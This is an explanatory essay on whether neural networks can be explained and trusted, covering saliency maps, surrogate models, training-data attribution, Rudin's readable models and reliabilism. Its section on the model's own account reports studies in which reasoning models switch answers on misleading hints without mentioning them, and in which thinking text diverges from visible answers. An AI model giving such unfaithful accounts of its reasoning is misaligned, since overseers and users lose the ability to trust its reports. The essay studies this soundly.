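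An engineer can use a camera sensor's quantum efficiency to calculate how many electrons a given amount of light will free, and how much that number will vary. Describing a neuron as "Colorado" is much less precise, because the description doesn't include how strongly the neuron will fire. When a neuron is missing, a judge working from such descriptions can repair only part of the damage.

The larger difference is in predicting how a part affects the final output. The engineer knows what the amplifier, the digitiser and the program will do with the electrons, and can calculate how a better sensor would change the finished picture. If a researcher doubles the activation of the Colorado neuron, the model may well write more about Colorado, but the researcher has to run the model to find out whether its answers about ski resorts or marijuana laws also change. The effect of switching the neuron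 off is no easier to predict, because other neurons may take over its role.

The engineer also knows how much light the sensor can take before its specifications stop applying. The Colorado neuron, by contrast, turned out to have a rare second mode in which it responds to tornadoes, which no one would have expected from the label "Colorado".

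## What counts as explaining a network's output, and can it be trusted without that?

Suppose a portrait comes out blurred because the photographer focused the lens at 2 m and the person stood 3 m away. This explanation refers to a part of the camera, the lens, and relies on a law it obeys, the lens formula. The photographer can also work out from it that focusing at 3 m or using a narrower aperture would have helped.

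If a neural network classifies a photograph of a melanoma as a harmless mole, the hospital may be able to get every weight and activation, but it can't point to a part that failed or a law from which the error follows. Researchers have developed several substitutes for such an explanation, and whether one is good enough depends partly on who wants the explanation.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, distinguishes four questions about a program that learned from data. The first is *what* it does, meaning which output it gives for which input. The second is *why* it does this, meaning which pattern in the world its outputs follow. The other two are *how* it gets from input to output and *where* in the hardware this happens. Zednik adapts the questions from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science.

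His main example is a program that estimates the risk of a loan. The clerk who enters the applicant's details only needs to know what goes in and what comes out, including whether to type the year of birth first. A colleague who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A rejected applicant wants to know why, and so does a regulator who suspects that the program treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. If the regulator is right, the engineers need to know how the program does this before they can change it efficiently. Where-questions come up less often, but they matter to someone recovering data from a crashed self-driving car.

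People can sometimes explain why a network produced an output without looking inside it. Zednik repeats a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photos of friendly tanks were sunny and all the photos of enemy tanks were cloudy, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know this, but doesn't need to know the network's weights.

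How-questions are harder, but researchers can answer some of them. In a study that Zednik describes, small networks read arithmetic expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) one symbol at a time. If a network works out the inner brackets first, it should hold −1 after reading the 3. If it keeps a running total and flips the signs as it goes, it should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained a second network to read the current total from the first one's activations, and its readings fitted the running-total method better. They could do this because they had written down two possible methods in advance, and nobody has a similar list for recognising a melanoma.

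Patients usually want a simpler explanation. Søgaard points out that a doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Researchers have tried to get both kinds of explanation from neural networks.

### Saliency maps and surrogate models

A saliency map, or heatmap, highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. One way to make a map is to work backwards from the output. If two neurons contributed 4 and 2 to the activation of a third, they get two thirds and one third of the responsibility for it. A program repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a score.

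When a network correctly reads a handwritten 2, the highlighted pixels may form a 2, which is reassuring. A map for the melanoma case might show that the network relied on the mole rather than a pen mark beside it, but it wouldn't show whether the mole's edge, colour or size made the difference. Zednik notes that maps are of limited use if people can't recognise anything in the highlighted parts.

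A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network. LIME, a popular method, makes one for a single input. A program changes the input slightly many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to them. For the XOR network with both inputs at 1, the result would be

output = 2 − x1 − x2

This formula is exact for inputs close to 1 and 1, and it suggests that raising either input lowers the output. But for inputs of 0 and 0, it gives 2, while the network gives 0. For small positive inputs, the correct surrogate is x1 + x2, in which raising either input raises the output. Each formula is correct in its own neighbourhood, but neither shows that the network counts how many inputs are on.

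Scores for individual inputs also depend on what one takes as zero. Suppose a program calculates risk as 2 × temperature + age. For a 60-year-old at 39 °C, temperature contributes 78 and age contributes 60. If a programmer switches to kelvin and subtracts a constant to compensate, every patient's risk stays the same, but temperature now contributes about 624, while age still contributes 60. Someone making a saliency map must similarly choose whether to treat a missing pixel as black, grey or a blur of its neighbours.

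A faithful explanation matches what the network computes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for this. The scores an explanation gives to parts of the input must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output when someone edits the input. The edits must also be of a kind that appeared in training. Many tests fail the second condition. If a researcher covers the mole in a photo with a grey square and the output changes, the reason may be that the training images had no grey squares on skin.

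Søgaard cites two studies that found saliency maps unreliable, one of them on medical images. Doboszewski and Elder summarise Cynthia Rudin's more general objection that a surrogate, a model that reproduces a black box's outputs, may not work the way the box does. Rudin's example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The journalists built a model that reproduced the program's results and showed racial bias, but they couldn't show that COMPAS reached its results in the same way. People can't learn from a surrogate whether race entered the calculation, though they can still measure from the outputs alone whether a program makes more errors for one group than another.

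Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that the program that produces the explanation is often opaque too, so a doctor who relies on a heatmap has exchanged one black box for another. This is fair for many heatmaps but seems less fair for a surrogate with three terms, which anyone can read. However, nobody knows how well that surrogate matches the network.

### Why a short explanation leaves things out

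Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book. Anyone who summarises *The Lord of the Rings* on one page has to leave out a great deal, and must leave out more to fit it on half a page. Research on summaries also finds that the more they abstract from the original, the more statements they contain that it doesn't support. He proposes treating an explanation the same way and looking for the surrogate that minimises

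disagreement with the network + λ × size of the surrogate

where λ sets how much we care about brevity. Say one surrogate has 10 numbers and disagrees with the network on 8 per cent of inputs, while another has 1,000 numbers and disagrees on 1 per cent. With λ at 0.0001, the totals are 0.081 and 0.11, so the short one wins. With λ at 0.00001, they are about 0.080 and 0.02, and the long one wins.

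Removing weights does little to make a network's output easier to explain. Søgaard notes that engineers can sometimes delete 19 of every 20 weights with only a small loss in performance, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000.

The formula makes the choice explicit, but it weights all disagreements equally. A hospital investigating a missed melanoma needs to understand one unusual case. The short surrogate may be wrong about such cases because its maker kept the network's typical behavior and dropped the exceptions.

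### Tracing an output to the training data

Training-data attribution scores each training example for its effect on a particular output. The score is supposed to estimate how that output would have changed if engineers had left out the example and retrained the network.

For a model simple enough, this is easy to check. Suppose a model "learns" the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by taking their average, which is 5. Without the 9, the average would be 3. An *influence function*, the best-known method of attribution, estimates this without recalculating the average. It finds how fast the average would move if the 9 counted slightly less, and then assumes that it keeps moving at the same rate until the 9 is gone:

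5 − (9 − 5)/3 ≈ 3.67

The estimate is poor with three numbers and would be excellent with 3,000, but a deep network is not an average. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that engineers rarely train a network until its error stops falling, and that the error often changes with the weights in ways that don't suit the method. The true answer also varies greatly by chance when the network is retrained. Leaving out one example at a time can miss the effects of a group. If the data include twenty copies of a misleading picture, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though together they caused the error.

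*LoRIF* (2026) shows how much work a proper check takes, even for the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers chose 50 of 1,024 training texts and retrained the model without each one in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out chance, keeping the starting weights and data order the same for all models within a seed. Each seed needed one run with nothing removed and 50 with one text removed, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Checking all 1,024 texts would have taken 51,250 runs.

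A test that takes less computation is to train models on random portions of the data and see whether the scores predict their outputs. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the evidence conflicts. BM25, a search method that matches words, does better on some benchmarks than methods that use the network's internals, and worse on others. Where BM25 does better, a researcher can learn more about where an answer came from by searching the training data than by examining the network.

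Søgaard considers these attributions generally unreliable. Two networks with different starting weights will learn from different examples even if they receive the same data in the same order, because an example changes the weights only to the extent that the network gets it wrong at that moment. This is why the perceptron's second training point did not change its weights.

A broad fact about the data can explain more than a list of examples. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) discusses a melanoma network that researchers trained mainly on pictures of white skin and that is therefore unreliable on other skin tones. If our imaginary patient had dark skin, this may be the best explanation available. Like the explanation of the blurred portrait, it predicts further errors and suggests a remedy. But it gives no mechanism and doesn't show why the network missed this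 mole when it may have caught others on similar skin.

### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the hospital used such a model, it might have a paragraph explaining that the mole had a regular edge and an even colour. The model's answer need not depend on the content of this paragraph, even though the paragraph looks like what the patient asked for. The model produces it one token at a time, like any other text.

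*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The chain must include everything in the question that affected the answer, the chain must be enough to determine the answer, and changing the chain must change the answer. If the last condition fails, the model may have got its answer directly from the question and written the chain as a plausible justification.

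One common test of a model's stated reasoning uses misleading hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and add, for example, a remark that an expert favours option C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C without mentioning the remark, its stated reasoning has left out something that affected its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that models trained to reason mention the hints they rely on less than 20 per cent of the time. Other studies have found their stated reasoning more faithful than that of models without this training, though far from perfect.

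Some models produce a long thinking text separate from the shorter answer users see, and the two don't always match. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six types of misleading hint, and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. The thinking text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of these cases, ranging from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. Some models may have chosen the wrong option without the hint's help, so not every case necessarily involves hidden influence. But anyone who read only the visible answers would have missed relevant information in many of them.

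Researchers also interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut a chain of thought short, put mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested the reasoning of 16 frontier models step by step. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74 to 88 per cent of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent were necessary on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

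A low figure doesn't always mean that the reasoning is for show. One of the tasks was to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, which a good model can do without any written steps. A step may also be unnecessary because another step repeats it. Task difficulty seems to matter, which is the main claim of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. It makes sense that a model depends more on written steps when the problem is too hard to solve without them.

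A patient or regulator would find a different test more useful. A second 2026 paper titled *Position*, which argues for training models to be self-consistent, changes the factor given as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the model's explanation is that it refused a loan because of low income and that the address made no difference, raising the income should change the decision and changing the address should not. A model that passes many such tests has given a useful account of its behaviour, even if its written steps don't correspond to anything in its layers.

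Nobody can assume that a model's stated reasoning will pass a test of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on arithmetic is weak evidence that a model will explain its classification of a mole faithfully. Researchers can instead draw attribution graphs from a model's internals, which don't rely on the model's own account, but these have worked for only some prompts.

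### Rudin's alternative

Rudin's answer is to stop explaining black boxes, at least where much is at stake, and use models that people can read from the start. For example, a court could use a short list of rules, and a defendant could check whether the clerk had entered the right age and number of convictions. The rules would be a faithful explanation because they would be the model itself.

The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin denies that this is generally true and thinks people can usually, with some extra work, build a readable model that is about as accurate. Doboszewski and Elder collect mixed evidence. Three physicists writing about the Large Hadron Collider said to expect a trade-off when a neural network is involved, but two astronomers who used readable methods to find star clusters produced catalogues similar in quality to existing ones.

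Doboszewski and Elder see a different drawback, that someone has to build in a good deal of expert knowledge. A court's statisticians can choose ten facts about a defendant and argue over how much each should count. An equivalent is harder to see for a million-pixel photograph of a mole, because dermatologists can't put everything they notice into rules.

Durán and Jongsma also ask whether insisting on readable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI. That worry seems too strong, since a short list of rules may predict reoffending quite well. It is more convincing for language models, which people use because nobody knows how to write down what they do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tries to extend Rudin's approach to these models by training one on the kinds of changes that researchers will later use to test explanations of it. If this works, the explanations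 should be more faithful than those for an ordinary model. But the paper's definition of faithfulness only requires them to predict the effects of certain changes, which is less than a court gets from a list of rules.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Others think that the demand for explanation is often misplaced, because people rely on many things they can't explain, including other people. Søgaard imagines a doctor called Mary whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in another man with bushy eyebrows, he suspects that they influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did. Nobody can print out the calculations in her brain, but a neural network's calculations can be printed out, so by this standard the network is less opaque than the doctor.

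In 2018, the philosophers Durán and Formanek proposed an account of justified trust called *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. In their view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Even if we don't know how an espresso machine works, a good cup today gives us reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if it is a bad machine that got lucky.

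But people do need some evidence that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- Engineers can verify that a program correctly carries out the mathematics it is supposed to, and validate its results against measurements.
- They can check whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, closely agreed on when it would peak, although one had 5 to 10 per cent more people infected.
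- The methods may have a long history of successes and failures.
- Experts can judge whether the assumptions and results are sensible, though Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Durán and Jongsma applied the idea to medicine, using an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and Durán has since extended it to algorithms more broadly. Durán and Jongsma admit that some of the sources need adjusting for AI. Verification seems to need the most adjustment. A simulation's programmers can compare their program with the equations it is meant to solve, but a melanoma network has no such equations, because nobody specified how it should tell one mole from another. Its makers can still validate it by comparing its answers with biopsies, but they have to rely more on such tests.

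Durán and Jongsma don't think a result's reliability is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. Even if the doctors knew how the program arrived at its estimate, they would still have to weigh the risks themselves.

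Paul Humphreys, whose work on opacity Durán and Formanek build on, has raised a harder problem for reliabilism. A program that identifies suspects from their faces might be right almost every time and still send an innocent person to prison. That person needs some way to contest the result, and a high success rate doesn't provide one. An explanation would be useful here even if it didn't make the program more accurate.

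### Microscopes and black holes

Scientific instruments are the best precedent for trust without understanding. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1983 discussion of microscopes. Biologists had used microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained in the 1870s how diffraction forms the image, but they could still test them. Hacking describes a tiny metal grid with labelled squares, made by drawing it large and shrinking it photographically. When a microscope shows the same grid and labels, we have good reason to trust the image, because we know what we drew. If microscopes that work on quite different physical principles then show the same structure in a cell, it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to be wrong in the same way.

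Doboszewski and Elder make a similar argument for using machine learning to photograph black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to act like a dish the size of the Earth. It has only a few dishes, so it works like a camera that catches a small fraction of the light. Software has to fill the gaps, and many images fit the same data. The work is also slow. The 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2017, and the next image, in 2024, used data from 2018. A neural network could speed this up, but astronomers could not follow how it arrived at an image.

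They set four conditions for relying on such a method. Its training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Astronomers must keep track of any bias from their own choices. They must test the method on something they have already studied by other means. If they want to use it on something new, its results must also agree with those of independent methods.

If the first three conditions are met, Doboszewski and Elder would let an opaque program monitor a black hole that astronomers have already imaged, at the same level of detail as the existing images. They are much more cautious about finer detail. PRIMO, a machine learning program but not a deep network, learned patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and used them to make the M87 image about twice as sharp. Some of the added detail is finer than the telescope can resolve, so it comes from the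 simulations, much as the Pixel's zoom model adds craters to photos of the moon. Doboszewski and Elder would not draw conclusions from that detail. PRIMO's makers also published a version blurred to the telescope's real resolution.

Scientists compared many simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy with 11 facts from observation, and none matched them all. They can't tell which of the simulations' assumptions cause the mismatches. Doboszewski and Elder find this more worrying than the opacity of machine learning, because any method that learns from these simulations may inherit their faults.

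Their argument is convincing for black holes, but they chose a case where mistakes seldom hurt anyone and where several teams can analyse the same data in different ways. They favour readable models for decisions about prison. A hospital might meet their last condition by having a dermatologist also examine every mole, but then the network would save little work.

### A good model of what?

Sullivan thinks scientists can learn about a subject from a model they don't fully understand, as long as they have good evidence connecting the model to the subject. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

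She supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque. The link is strong for the melanoma network, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. It is weaker for Deep Patient, which learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 diseases, including schizophrenia. That network was surprisingly poor at predicting an ordinary form of diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes routinely, so having been tested for it was little evidence that a patient would develop it. If so, the network was partly learning when doctors order tests.

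The third network guessed whether people were gay or straight from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it picked out the gay one 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexuality and face shape. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with these hormones, so its accuracy provided very little evidence about the origins of sexuality.

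Sullivan is right that opacity can't account for the difference between these cases. But her argument still requires some knowledge of the network, because someone must check that its success with melanoma has to do with moles and not something else in the pictures. She thinks saliency maps are good enough for this, which is optimistic given the studies that found them unreliable. Link uncertainty also concerns what we can learn about cancer in general, while a patient whose melanoma the network missed is asking about one output. Strong evidence that appearance matters doesn't explain that output.

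### When the inputs change

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and that we still hold the doctors responsible for the results. The same is true of photographers and cameras. But doctors and photographers trust their devices partly because somebody else understands them. If a user asks a neural network's makers about a strange output, the makers will mostly describe how well the network did in tests.

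The lack of an explanation may not matter much while conditions stay the same. A network that has correctly classified thousands of moles may deserve more trust than a well-understood device that is often wrong. Reliabilism runs into difficulty when conditions change. Durán and Formanek warn against moving a method that worked in one field into a completely different one. They say a process reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one, but someone has to decide which situations count as similar.

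Camera engineers can usually tell from the design which conditions will make a camera fail and which won't. They know that the colour of a jacket won't affect the focus but that too much light will fill the pixels. When that happens, the photographer sees a white patch and knows that something went wrong.

With a network, the differences that matter may be ones researchers didn't expect. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated from a single galaxy how much matter a simulated universe contains, to within about 10 per cent. It was trained on one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, and failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA. A network trained on SIMBA also failed on IllustrisTNG. Both sets were serious attempts to simulate the same kind of universe, and because the network is opaque, researchers can't easily find out which difference between them made it fail.

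Differences between hospitals can also affect reliability. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A program can fail without looking any different. A melanoma network with only two labels will assign one of them to a mole on skin unlike any in its training data, and even to a photograph of a bicycle.

Even a partial explanation can add to the evidence from testing. Once Pomerleau knew that his driving network was following the grass, he could predict trouble on any road without grassy edges, including roads he had never tested it on. Durán and Jongsma accept that some insight into a program's workings can count as further evidence of its reliability, though they don't think it is enough by itself.

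A hospital that can't explain how the melanoma network reaches its answers can still test it on new kinds of cases. Before using the network on patients with darker skin, the hospital can run it on several hundred of their moles and compare its answers with biopsy results. It may have to repeat the test when it buys a new camera, opens a clinic with different lighting or starts treating children. A camera's makers can work out from its design which changes of this kind will matter, but the hospital has to guess which ones to test.
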